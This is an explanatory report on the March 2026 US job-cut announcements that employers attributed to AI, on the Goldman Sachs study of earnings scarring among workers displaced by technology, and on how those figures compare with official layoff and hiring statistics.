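# US layoffs in March 2026 and the reception of the Goldman Sachs study of workers displaced by technology

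## What happened in early April 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

In March 2026 employers in the United States announced plans to cut 60,620 jobs, and they attributed more of those cuts to artificial intelligence (AI) than to any other cause. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that sells job-search help for laid-off staff, published the count on 2 April in its *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026). On 6 April Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, published a study of Americans who had lost jobs to technology since 1980. Those workers' earnings had lagged behind other people's for a decade. The study covered earlier waves of technology, but the headlines were mostly about AI.

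### From 2 to 7 April

Challenger, Gray & Christmas released its report at 7:30 a.m. Eastern time under the headline "Layoffs rise 25% to 60,620 in March", though the firm had counted announced job cuts. Bloomberg published *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026) the same minute. The article emphasized technology companies, which had announced more cuts than any other industry, and reported that AI accounted for a quarter of the cuts across all industries.

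The official jobs report came out on Friday 3 April at 8:30 a.m. and, at least on its face, showed the opposite. *The Employment Situation* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's statistical agency for work and pay, reported that employers had 178,000 more people on their payrolls in March than in February and that the unemployment rate was 4.3%. Some of the March gain was a rebound from February, when payrolls shrank by 133,000. Doctors' offices, for example, gained 35,000 jobs in March as workers returned from a strike. Payroll employment had barely changed over the previous twelve months.

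On Monday the Goldman study reached the public within hours. By 11:15 a.m. in New York, Sor (2026) had reported in Business Insider's *Goldman says AI disruption will have a 'scarring effect'* that workers displaced by AI could face "a decade of lower wages". In CNN's *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment*, Wallace wrote that the note explored what AI-related displacement might do in the longer run, and that the economists had drawn their evidence from the recent past.

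Fortune ran two easily confused Goldman stories that afternoon, both by the same journalist. *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published at 1:10 p.m., reported a separate estimate by another of the bank's economists, Elsie Peng, of how far AI had held down US employment over the past year. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published at 3:58 p.m., covered Mei and Rindels. It opened with a warning for workers displaced by AI but gave most weight to a finding at odds with the mood that week, that young graduates had coped better than older workers in the past. Lichtenberg and Wallace also both mentioned an older Goldman forecast that AI could displace 6–7% of US workers. Someone following the news from Thursday to Monday could therefore have seen a count of announcements, an estimate of AI's effect on total employment,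 a forecast for the coming decade and a history of people who lost their jobs as far back as the 1980s, all under headlines about AI and jobs.

On the same Monday, a piece in The Washington Times (2026) was already asserting that Americans were watching "an AI-caused jobs crisis unfold in real time". The trade press picked the study up on Tuesday 7 April, and HR Grapevine's *'FOBO'* (2026) presented it as a blunt warning to tech workers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news of harm done by AI, and the Goldman study was entered there the same Tuesday as a case of such harm. The study is about earlier technologies, but OECD's *AI-Driven Job Displacement Causes Lasting Socioeconomic Harm in the US* (2026), a summary labelled as AI-generated, describes it as research on "AI-driven job loss" and on harm that AI has "directly caused". The OECD attaches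 a notice that such entries do not represent its official views.

### The two publishers

Outplacement is a service that employers buy for people they are letting go. A coach helps them find another job, start a business or plan for retirement. James E. Challenger lost his job in 1961 and found little help available. In 1966 he founded Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which describes itself as the first outplacement firm in the United States. The firm also coaches executives and publishes research on the job market.

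Laid-off people use the service, but Challenger, Gray & Christmas markets it to employers, promising their personnel departments programmes that deliver "ROI [return on investment] and goodwill". *Return on investment of high-quality outplacement programs*, an article that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in 2005, argued that employers who pay for good outplacement save money on a downsizing, partly through lower unemployment insurance costs, less turnover and fewer lawsuits.

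The firm therefore has something to sell when employers cut jobs, and a monthly number that newspapers repeat is good publicity. That is a reason to treat its commentary on the job market with some caution, but there is less reason to distrust the count, which adds up what employers themselves announced and goes back to 1989. The firm's April release also included a less alarming fact, that cuts in the first quarter were the lowest for any first quarter since 2022.

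Goldman Sachs is an investment bank, and Mei, Rindels and Peng work in its research department. The bank says the department's research is "primarily produced for an institutional investing client base", such as pension funds and asset managers. Its *Global Investment Research* page lists the markets those clients trade in, which are shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. Notes go to clients first, and most other people learn of them from journalists. The bank sometimes releases a public version later. It released one for Peng's estimate, *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026), on 24 April, eighteen days after Fortune's story. Until then, most readers had to rely on the journalists' wording.

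Fortune wrote in its headline that AI was "cutting" jobs, while the bank wrote in its summary that AI had reduced monthly payroll growth. The two can affect workers very differently.

### Announced cuts, layoffs and net losses

Suppose a software company announces in March that it will cut 100 jobs. Over the next six months, 40 people accept early retirement, the company lays off 50, and it drops the plan to cut the last ten. It also hires 70 salespeople. The job-cut announcement was for 100, the number of layoffs is 50, and the net fall in employment is 20, since 90 people left and 70 joined. A journalist could correctly use any of these three figures in a headline about the company's job losses.

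The real data have the same gaps. A job-cut announcement is an employer's published plan, which the employer may carry out later, only in part, or abroad. Challenger, Gray & Christmas notes that some of the reductions it counts are early retirements. Its March figure for technology came mainly from a workforce reduction that the computer maker Dell disclosed in an annual filing. Such filings cover the past year, so some of those jobs may have gone well before March. The software company Oracle had reportedly begun laying people off in late March but had released no total.

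The official count of layoffs, called layoffs and discharges, covers workers whose employers ended their jobs in a given month, including those fired for misconduct. The March figure was not available in early April. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published it on 5 May in *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), which also shows how layoffs differ from a net loss of jobs. Employers laid off or discharged 1.9 million people in March, and another 3.2 million quit. With retirements and other departures, 5.4 million people left their jobs. Employers hired 5.6 million people that month, so employment rose.

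This churn is normal. Joseph Briggs, who leads Goldman Sachs' global economics team, says in *How will AI impact the labor market* that the US economy creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. A technology could destroy many jobs without reducing total employment if new ones appeared fast enough, but the people who lost the old jobs would not necessarily get the new ones.

AI can also leave employment lower than it would otherwise have been even if nobody is laid off. If employers would have added 50,000 jobs in a month but add only 34,000 because of AI, then AI has reduced payroll growth by 16,000. All 16,000 could be jobs that employers never advertised. Peng's estimate is this kind of comparison between actual employment and what it would otherwise have been. She inferred it from statistical patterns across occupations and had no list of people who had lost their jobs.

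### Who counts as displaced

A displaced worker is someone who lost a job because their position or workplace disappeared, not because of their own conduct or choice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has surveyed displaced workers every two years since 1984. It counts people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job for one of three reasons: the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or the employer abolished their position or shift. If an insurance company buys software to process claims and abolishes a clerk's position, for example, the clerk is a displaced worker. A colleague who is fired for stealing or resigns for better pay does not count, nor does a graduate who would have applied for the clerk's job the next year, even though the software eliminated that opening.

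Many of the official figures on how displaced workers fare cover only those the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls long-tenured, who had held the lost job for three years or more. The Bureau's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) is limited to this group. These workers had more to lose, in pay built up over time and in skills suited to one employer, so their experience may not be typical of everyone who loses a job.

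For each decade since 1980, Mei and Rindels identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most steeply. These are technology-disrupted occupations, and a technology-displaced worker is someone displaced from one of them. The phrase is easy to misread, as HR Grapevine did when it wrote "tech workers." A technology-disrupted occupation need not be in the technology industry. The clerk above could belong to one, while a programmer displaced during a decade when demand for programmers was rising would not. A technology-displaced worker did not necessarily lose the job to a machine, since someone in a shrinking occupation can also lose a job because the employer was badly run.

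### Real earnings, percent and percentage points

Real earnings are earnings adjusted for inflation. If a worker's pay rises from $50,000 to $55,000 while prices rise by 10%, her real earnings have not changed, because $55,000 now buys what $50,000 did before. The Goldman Sachs study adjusts for inflation, which matters a lot over the four decades it covers. Most monthly news about pay uses unadjusted figures, such as the 3.5% annual rise in average hourly earnings that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 3 April.

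The other distinction is between percentage points and percent, which several journalists confused. A percentage point is the unit for the gap between two percentages. The unemployment rate fell from 4.4% in February to 4.3% in March, a fall of 0.1 percentage points, or about 2.3 percent, since 0.1 is about 2.3% of 4.4. A careless writer can make the same change look small or large by choosing one figure over the other.

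Mei and Rindels reported that over ten years the real earnings of technology-displaced workers grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced. If both groups started at $50,000 and the never-displaced saw real growth of 30% (an invented figure), the never-displaced would end at $65,000. With growth 10 percentage points lower, or 20%, the displaced workers would end at $60,000. Futurism, a technology news site, wrote instead that earnings had grown at a rate "nearly 10 percent slower". Growth 10 percent slower than 30% is 27%, which would put the displaced workers at $63,500 and shrink the gap from $5,000 to $1,500. Wallace made a different mistake, writing that real earnings after ten years were 10 percentage points below those of other workers. The 10-point gap is in earnings growth, and in this example it leaves the displaced workers earning about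 7.7% less than the others.

The displaced workers in the same example are "poorer" only relative to where they would probably have been had they kept their jobs, but they are better off than they were at the start. Economists use the term "scarring" for such harm to earnings, employment or wealth when it lasts for years after a job loss. It usually means a shortfall relative to comparable people. The phrase "yearslong pay cut" in Sor's headline suggests that pay stays below its old level, but a gap in growth alone can't support that claim.

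### The question the coverage raised

According to that week's news, employers were cutting jobs and naming AI as the reason, and people who lose jobs to technology earn less for years. Readers could easily conclude that AI was already putting Americans out of work and that those workers would earn less into the 2030s.

Each link can fail separately. Employers may cite AI for layoffs that had another cause. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, distinguished companies where AI can take over the work, such as coding, from companies that were "shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs". The second kind cut jobs to free up money for AI, without having automated the work. Mei and Rindels wrote only that AI-driven displacement "could" impose lasting costs, because their evidence came from earlier technologies, which may not be a good guide to AI.

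AI was the most cited reason for announced cuts every month from March to July, then dropped to fourth, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026). In October, Mei followed up with data on workers displaced since 2025 from AI-exposed jobs, which have many tasks that AI could perform or assist with. These workers were taking about a month longer than other displaced workers to find new jobs, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. Do these figures show that AI is costing people their jobs, and that those people will be poorer for years?

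## Employers' announcements: the 60,620 job cuts of March 2026

The evidence that employers were already cutting jobs because of AI came largely from the monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas. A single large employer can move that count, and Dell probably accounted for most of the rise from February to March 2026. Dell's cuts may also have made AI the most cited reason for layoffs in March.

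### How the firm counts a job cut

CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges and publishes short guides to economic data, says the count is based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. The firm that compiles the count also uses company statements, annual filings and the news. In July 2026, for example, it recorded 12 cuts at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, where a nurses' union had protested against the cuts in a press release.

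The firm counts a cut when the employer makes it public, which can be years before anyone leaves. In November 2026 the household-goods maker Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld (2026) mentioned the plan in *Challenger Report* when describing that month's cuts in consumer products. Where an employer gives a range or a plan over several years, the firm "records the announced figure", according to a note in its *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). The firm can also count cuts late, as it did with Dell's filing.

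CME Group warns that the count of announced cuts has other limits. It does not separate layoffs from attrition, which means leaving a job empty when someone quits or retires. It omits jobs eliminated in small batches over a long period, so a company that lets 20 people go every month may never appear. It is also not seasonally adjusted, although employers have on average announced more cuts in the first quarter (207,756 since 1989) than in the third (176,025). CME Group therefore prefers to compare a month with the same month a year earlier.

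The 60,620 announced cuts equal about 3% of the official March count of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges. But the firm publishes its figures within days of the end of the month, about a month before the official layoff figures, and gives reasons for the cuts.

The firm's figures by location also need careful reading. It explained in *Pharma and Finance Lead as August 2025 Job Cuts Rise 39%* (2025) that it assigns cuts to a company's headquarters unless the announcement names another location. In the first quarter of 2025, it assigned 278,711 cuts, more than half the national total, to the District of Columbia because the federal government was shedding staff, though many of those people worked elsewhere.

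### One reason for each job

The cuts listed under each reason in the *March 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) add up to exactly 60,620, so the firm gives each job only one reason. It must often have to choose between several. Cuts at a company that shuts an office in a reorganization meant to save money could go under "closing", "restructuring" or "cost-cutting". By August the list had 26 reasons, some of them very specific, such as "cattle shortage", under which the firm put 2,500 cuts in the food industry.

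AI has had its own entry since 2023. The firm's July *Challenger Report* (2026) uses two cases to explain which cuts it counts as AI. The firm counted the cuts at Visa, the payments company, which announced a 7% reduction as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work. Montefiore, a hospital system, eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting software from Datavant, a company that advertises its AI tools. The union said that Montefiore was replacing people with AI, and hospital leaders called this "misleading". The firm filed the 12 cuts under "technological update (possibly AI)", which it uses when an employer gives new technology as the main reason and only alludes to AI.

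The AI count therefore reflects the reasons employers choose to give and does not independently measure what drove each cut, as Human Resources Director's trade-press article *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) also points out.

Some employers who would have cited "automation" or "new technology" in 2025 probably cited "AI" a year later. In the first eight months of 2025, the firm recorded 10,375 cuts under AI and 20,219 under technological updates, which included automation and possible uses of AI. In the same months of 2026, it recorded 116,175 under AI and 1,365 under technological updates. AI-attributed cuts rose elevenfold, but the two categories together rose a little less than fourfold. Andy Challenger said in July that the messaging had "swung from hedging to aggressively citing it", because naming AI can win over investors.

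### What employers announced in March

Technology companies announced 18,720 of March's 60,620 cuts, 24% more than in March 2025. That brought the sector's total for the quarter to 52,050, up 40% from a year earlier. The firm sorted the cuts in all industries by reason as follows.

| Reason | March 2026 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 15,341 | 27,645 |
| Closing | 13,931 | 37,405 |
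| Restructuring | 8,726 | 37,916 |
| Market and economic conditions | 6,597 | 45,103 |
| Cost-cutting | 6,514 | 15,982 |
| Contract loss | 401 | 31,817 |
| All other reasons | 9,110 | 21,494 |
| Total | 60,620 | 217,362 |

Employers attributed 25% of the job cuts they announced in March to AI, more than to any other reason. For the year to date, AI ranked fifth, with 13% of cuts. The firm reported both rankings in its release and put the monthly one in the headline.

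A few very large announcements can decide which industry or reason ranks first in one month, and may have no effect on the next month's figures. Employers blamed lost contracts for nearly 32,000 cuts in the quarter but for almost none in March. Transportation has the same pattern, with 31,243 cuts in January and 539 in March.

Employers also announced plans to hire 32,826 people in March, up 157% from February and 149% from March 2025. Just over a fifth of the planned hires were for seasonal summer jobs. Hiring plans for the quarter were down 6% from a year earlier. Subtracting planned hires from planned cuts does not give the net loss of jobs, because most employers hire without announcing it. Employers made 5.6 million actual hires in March, according to official data.

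### March against February, and against March 2025

The March total was 25% higher than February's 48,307 and 78% lower than the 275,240 of March 2025.

The fall from March 2025 is almost entirely due to fewer federal job cuts. Government employers announced 216,915 cuts in March 2025 and 1,127 in March 2026. The April *Challenger Report* (2026) attributes 99.9% of the 2025 government cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's programme for shrinking the federal workforce. Excluding government jobs, announced cuts rose 2%, from 58,325 in March 2025 to 59,493 in March 2026.

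The same subtraction for the whole first quarter leaves 217,607 cuts outside government in 2025 and 215,092 in 2026, a fall of 1%. In the release, Andy Challenger likewise described 2026 as "closely following the pattern of 2025" once the federal layoffs were set aside.

Announced job cuts rose 25% from February to March, but February's total was unusually low. March's total was 44% below the 108,435 cuts that employers announced in January.

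On the firm's own data, job cuts in the first quarter of 2026 were somewhat above normal but far below crisis levels. Employers announced 217,362 cuts, the lowest first-quarter total since 2022, though the totals for 2023, 2024 and 2025 were all high. The 2026 figure was 5% above the average for first quarters from 1989 to 2025, but a few years with very high totals, including 2002, 2009 and 2025, raise that average. The median was 170,615, and the 2026 total was higher than in 26 of the previous 37 first quarters. These totals are not adjusted for the growth of the workforce since 1989.

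### Dell's annual filing

The firm attributed March's total for technology job cuts "primarily" to the workforce reduction reported in Dell's annual filing. Dell submitted the filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, on 16 March, according to CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent*.

Dell had 97,000 employees on 30 January 2026, down from 108,000 a year earlier, according to the passage quoted by CFO Dive (2026). Dell attributed the fall to "disciplined cost management", with measures including "employee reorganizations" and "limitation of external hiring". The 11,000 jobs had therefore all gone before February, some perhaps nearly a year earlier, so none were lost in March and Dell was not announcing a plan.

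The 11,000 figure is the fall in Dell's global workforce, not a count of American layoffs, according to People Matters' *Dell workforce declines by about 11,000 employees in fiscal 2026*. It is a net figure, so it also includes people who left voluntarily and whom Dell did not replace. FOX 10 Phoenix's *More tech layoffs* notes that Dell did not say how many people it had laid off and how many positions it had left open. There must have been many layoffs, since Dell recorded $569 million in severance charges for the year, according to Fox Business' *Dell workforce shrinks by 10% for third consecutive year*.

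The March report does not give the number of cuts the firm recorded for Dell or the reason for them, but its tables narrow down both. If "primarily" means more than half of the technology total, Dell accounted for at least 9,361 cuts. The state table is consistent with the full 11,000. In Texas, where Dell has its headquarters, the firm recorded 15,793 cuts in March, after only 1,560 in January and February combined. Without 11,000 cuts from Dell, the national total for March would have been 49,620, up 3% from February instead of 25%.

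Unless the firm divided Dell's cuts among several reasons, it must have filed them under AI, because only AI and closings have totals of at least 9,361 in the March table, and a company-wide fall in headcount is not a closing. In that case, all other employers together cited AI for between about 4,300 and 6,000 cuts in March, compared with 4,680 in February, and AI would have ranked fifth among the month's reasons without Dell.

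This inference could be wrong, because the firm may have split the entry or used "primarily" loosely. The passage CFO Dive quoted also does not mention AI, and by the test the firm described in July, that omission should have kept Dell out of the category. Perhaps the firm included Dell because of its heavy spending on AI equipment. Andy Challenger took a broad view in April, when he said of technology companies that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" being replaced. The headline was based on how the firm labelled such cuts, which does not establish whether AI caused them.

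Dell also complicates the comparison with 2025. Its previous annual report, covered by Reuters in *Dell's workforce drops 10% in fiscal 2025*, also came out in March and showed a fall of 12,000. If the March 2025 count also included Dell's reduction, the company accounted for most of that month's 15,055 technology cuts. Cuts in the rest of the industry would then have risen from about 3,000 in March 2025 to about 7,700 in March 2026, much more steeply than the published 24%, though from a low base. Excluding Dell therefore weakens the case for a surge since February but may strengthen the case for one since 2025, at least within technology.

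### Two totals for AI since 2023

The firm published two totals for job cuts attributed to AI since it began tracking them in 2023. The total is 107,094 in the PDF of the March report and 99,470 in the web version, also titled *Challenger Report* (2026).

The gap of 7,624 equals the number of AI-attributed cuts in January. The web version includes, apparently by accident, a paragraph left over from the previous month, which puts those cuts at 4,680 for February and 12,304 for January and February together, leaving 7,624 for January. Whoever prepared the PDF seems to have added January's figure twice.

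Later reports confirm that the lower number, 99,470, is right. The *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) gives 173,568 cuts since 2023, of which 101,743 came in 2026. That leaves 71,825 for 2023 to 2025, and adding the 27,645 from the first quarter of 2026 gives 99,470. The figure of 107,094 is therefore wrong, though the error changes little.

### From April to November

The later reports allow a test of whether March was the start of a trend.

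| Month of 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed job cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | 4,680 | 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | about 4,000 | 9% |
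| October | 43,994 | about 1,300 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

For the next two months, March seemed to have been the start of a trend. AI-attributed cuts rose to 21,490 in April and 38,579 in May, the most the firm had recorded. The May *Challenger Report* (2026) noted that AI-attributed cuts for the year had already passed the total for all of 2025. Technology companies announced 38,242 cuts that month, and employers also attributed most of the 5,731 cuts in financial technology to AI. Even if Dell did account for March's figure, it played no part in those for April and May.

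Job cuts attributed to AI then fell. In August, AI ranked behind restructuring, market conditions and closings as a reason for cuts. The year's AI total was about 120,000 at the end of September, and October added only about 1,300. Announced cuts for all reasons were also low by then, and October had the fewest for that month since 2023, according to Bramwell (2026), in *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years*.

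Employers attributed 31,039 job cuts to AI in October 2025, Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune. That was about twice the March 2026 figure of 15,341. The number fell to 142 in December, so a comparison that starts there shows a steep rise by March but leaves out the higher October figure.

Job cuts attributed to AI jumped again in November 2026. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported 20,992 such cuts that month, a sixteenfold increase according to the title of its article, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The total for the year so far reached 142,393, up 160% from the same months of 2025.

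The monthly figures vary too much for three or four months to establish a trend, so March alone was poor evidence of one. The rise is much clearer from year to year. The firm recorded about 17,000 AI-attributed cuts in 2023 and 2024 together, 54,836 in 2025 and 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026. Some of that growth must come from the change in wording, but probably not all of it, since the total number of cuts attributed to either AI or technological updates also grew.

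Total announced cuts fell while those attributed to AI rose. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier. Even without government jobs, the total was down by more than a fifth. AI's share of the cuts rose from 5% in 2025 to 21%. If AI was adding to job cuts, cuts for other reasons were falling faster. Employers may also have been citing AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The announcements alone don't show which explanation is right.

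The November cuts differ from the spring's in which industries cited AI, and that could turn out to matter. In July the firm still described AI-related cuts as limited outside technology, and it had recorded only one case in health care, 39 jobs at a Californian telehealth company. In November technology companies announced 6,949 cuts in total, so at least 14,000 of the 20,992 AI-attributed cuts came from other industries. "What is different is who is citing it," Andy Challenger said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). He named consumer goods makers and insurers, and said they were tying AI to long-term plans. Dell's 11,000 jobs had already gone when the firm counted them, but some of the people whose jobs were counted in November may still be doing them in 2029.

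## Official statistics: how many Americans were being laid off

American employers laid off or fired about 1.9 million people in March 2026, roughly thirty times the number of job cuts they announced. Layoffs were somewhat higher than in February but fell back in April, and by October they were below 1.6 million. The official figures therefore show no wave of layoffs starting that spring, but they do show weak hiring, which made losing a job more costly.

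### How the government counts

The layoff figure comes from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a random sample of about 21,000 workplaces how many people they hired and how many left. The layoff category also includes people fired for misconduct, seasonal workers whose jobs ended on schedule, and anyone suspended without pay for more than a week.

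| | March 2025 | February 2026 | March 2026, first published | March 2026, revised | April 2026, first published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs and discharges | 1,595,000 | 1,714,000 | 1,867,000 | 1,884,000 | 1,692,000 |
| Layoff rate (% of employment) | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Hires | 5,333,000 | 4,899,000 | 5,554,000 | 5,535,000 | 5,116,000 |
| Hiring rate (% of employment) | 3.4% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

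The Bureau described March's layoffs as "little changed" from February but reported an increase of 272,000 from a year earlier. In April, however, layoffs were 126,000 lower than a year earlier.

The payroll gain of 178,000 and the unemployment rate of 4.3% come from two other surveys. According to CME Group, the payroll survey covers 650,000 worksites and the unemployment survey covers 60,000 households. The first payroll figure for a month can change a lot; the Bureau first reported a loss of 92,000 jobs for February, then revised the loss to 133,000 a month later. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it can fall because some of them give up.

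The Labor Department also publishes a weekly count of initial claims, which are new applications for unemployment benefits filed with state offices. A sudden wave of layoffs would normally appear in this count before other official measures. But econjared points out in *Are Layoffs Accelerating?* that claims lag the notices large employers must give before mass layoffs. Some people who lose their jobs also never file a claim.

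### Where layoffs rose

Professional and business services, a group that ranges from computer consultants to office cleaners, accounted for most of the rise in layoffs. Employers in that group laid off 561,000 people in March, according to revised figures, up from 377,000 a year earlier. In April the number fell to 449,000, lower than in April 2025.

The rise was steadier in the information industry, which includes software publishers, telephone companies and film studios. Layoffs there rose from 36,000 in March 2025 to 60,000 in March 2026 and stayed at 60,000 in April. This fits reports of job cuts at technology companies, though the industry accounts for only about 3% of all layoffs. In finance and insurance, where much of the work is also done at a computer, layoffs fell over the year from 37,000 to 26,000.

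Layoffs at the largest private workplaces, those with 5,000 or more employees, rose from 18,000 in February to 39,000 in March. But these workplaces accounted for only 2% of private-sector layoffs, while those with fewer than 250 employees accounted for about three-quarters. Many of the small workplaces are branches of big companies, because the survey counts each site separately. Most of the others are businesses whose layoffs would never make the news, so counts of layoff announcements leave out nearly all of them.

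### Announced cuts as a share of layoffs

Dividing the announced cuts by the official number of layoffs gives a sense of their size. Employers laid off 1,548,000 people in March, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, before seasonal adjustment, which removes changes that recur at the same time each year. The adjusted figure is better known, but Challenger, Gray & Christmas does not adjust its count of announced cuts, so the unadjusted figure is the fairer comparison.

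| | Share of 1,884,000 layoffs (adjusted) | Share of 1,548,000 layoffs (unadjusted) |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts (60,620) | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| AI-attributed job cuts (15,341) | 0.8% | 1.0% |

AI-attributed cuts thus equaled about 1% of layoffs. Even May's record 38,579 would equal only 2% to 2.5% of March's layoffs.

The 1% figure does not measure the share of layoffs caused by AI, because some announced cuts, such as Dell's, were not layoffs in March, and the official count includes firings that no employer would announce. The true share could be higher, because a small firm that replaced two bookkeepers with software would add to the official count without announcing anything.

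Announced job cuts can differ widely from official layoffs, as the federal cuts of 2025 show. Government employers announced 216,915 job cuts in March 2025, but the official count shows only 8,000 layoffs of federal workers that month and 6,000 in April. Many federal workers instead accepted offers to resign and left months later. Without a repeat of those announcements, total announced cuts were 78% lower in March 2026 than a year earlier, while official layoffs were 18% higher.

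The official count is also too imprecise to show an effect as small as the one employers reported. When the Bureau revised its March figure, it added 17,000 layoffs, more than the 15,000 cuts that employers attributed to AI that month. For August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) added 127,000, twice the total of announced cuts in March.

### Few layoffs and few hires

Finding work can be hard even when layoffs are low. Suppose 100 people in a town lose their jobs every month, and 30% of the town's unemployed find work each month. The average search then takes 3.3 months, and about 333 people are unemployed at any time. If only 25% find work each month, the average search takes four months and the number of unemployed people rises to 400. If layoffs also fall to 83 a month, the number stays at about 333 and the unemployment rate doesn't change, but the share of people still searching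 six months after losing a job rises from 12% to 18%.

According to the San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026), the share of unemployed Americans who find work fell from 30% to 25% between January 2023 and January 2026, while unemployment stayed relatively low. Economists at the Richmond Fed found that the decline was concentrated among people with a strong attachment to work. Their job-finding rate fell 13 percentage points between November 2022 and September 2025, against 2 points for people with a weaker attachment. The 13-point drop, which happened without a recession, was about two-thirds of the 19-point drop for the same group in the Great Recession of 2007–2009.

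Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, and the term broadly fits spring 2026. Andrew Flowers, chief economist at the recruitment firm Appcast, used it in IndustryWeek's *March Jobs Report* (2026) and warned that large monthly swings in employment were hiding the pattern. March was a partial exception, since hires, quits and layoffs all rose. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research arm, thought this might be a sign that the market was starting to move again. Samuel Tombs of the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics was more sceptical, telling clients that job openings in March were still 3% below their 2025 average, according to CFO Dive. The hiring rate fell back to 3.2% in April, which supported his view.

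Before the pandemic the hiring rate was normally about 3.9%, according to ZipRecruiter's *April Job Openings Surge to Near Two-Year High, But Hiring Pulls Back* (2026). With about 158 million people on payrolls, employers made roughly 1.1 million fewer hires in April than they would have at that rate. This was partly because fewer employees were quitting and needing to be replaced. The share who quit each month was 1.9%, down from 2.3% before the pandemic. Fewer quits also meant fewer vacancies for people without jobs.

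The missing hires far outnumber the job cuts attributed to AI, so if AI was hurting workers on a large scale in spring 2026, it was more likely through jobs that employers never filled than through layoffs. But weak hiring could also have other causes. Job finding began to decline around the start of 2023, when few employers were using AI much. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, had also made the outlook for hiring less certain, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

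### What workers expected

Workers seem to have seen the labour market in much the same way. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys about 1,300 heads of household online every month, each of whom stays in the panel for up to a year. In March, they put their chance of losing their job within twelve months at 14.4% on average, and their chance of finding another if they did at 45.9%, according to the New York Fed's *Short-Term Inflation Expectations Increase as Gas Price Growth Expectations Spike* (2026).

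The fear of losing a job was close to its long-run average of 14.15%, according to YCharts' *US Job Separation Expectations* (2026). Confidence about finding another job within three months was well below normal. The March figure was about eight percentage points below the long-run average of 54.16% reported in YCharts' *US Job Finding Expectations* (2026).

The April survey ran from the 1st to the 30th, so it covered the weeks after the headlines about AI and layoffs, but the answers hardly changed. Respondents put the chance of losing a job at 14.6% and of finding one at 46.0%, according to the New York Fed's *Short-Term Inflation Expectations Increase Further, Longer-Term Expectations Stable* (2026). They were more pessimistic about the country than about themselves, and saw a 43.9% chance that US unemployment would be higher in a year. That was the highest figure since April 2025, but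 most of the increase had come in March, before the headlines. Expectations about their own prospects worsened slightly in May, to a 15.1% chance of losing a job and a 43.7% chance of finding one.

Workers put their chance of losing a job at about 14% on average, which is not obviously exaggerated. At March's rate of 1.2% a month, employers would lay off the equivalent of 14% of their workforce in a year. But some people lose several short-term jobs in a year, so the share of workers who lose at least one would be smaller. Workers' expectations are best read as a record of mood because, as Liberty Street Economics' *Can Workers Predict Job Finding and Job Loss?* (2026) notes, workers may be too pessimistic about losing a job or too optimistic about finding one.

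In *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels*, Derby (2026) reported that Americans' expectation that unemployment would rise was at its highest in October since April 2020, early in the pandemic. Americans also saw a greater risk to their own jobs than in September, though still a fairly low one, but also a better chance of finding new work.

### The latest figures

Layoffs were lower in October 2026 than in March. Employers laid off 1,567,000 people, or 1.0% of employment, according to *Job Market* (Carter, 2026). *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) described that rate as "near historic lows". The hiring rate was 3.4%, still below the pre-pandemic norm.

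Job openings reached 7.739 million, the most since May 2024. Irwin pointed out that much of the increase was in white-collar fields that seem most vulnerable to AI, with 162,000 more openings in finance and insurance and 108,000 more in professional and business services. This is some evidence that demand for such workers has not collapsed, but openings don't always lead to hires. In April, openings in professional and business services had jumped by 668,000 without any rise in hiring there.

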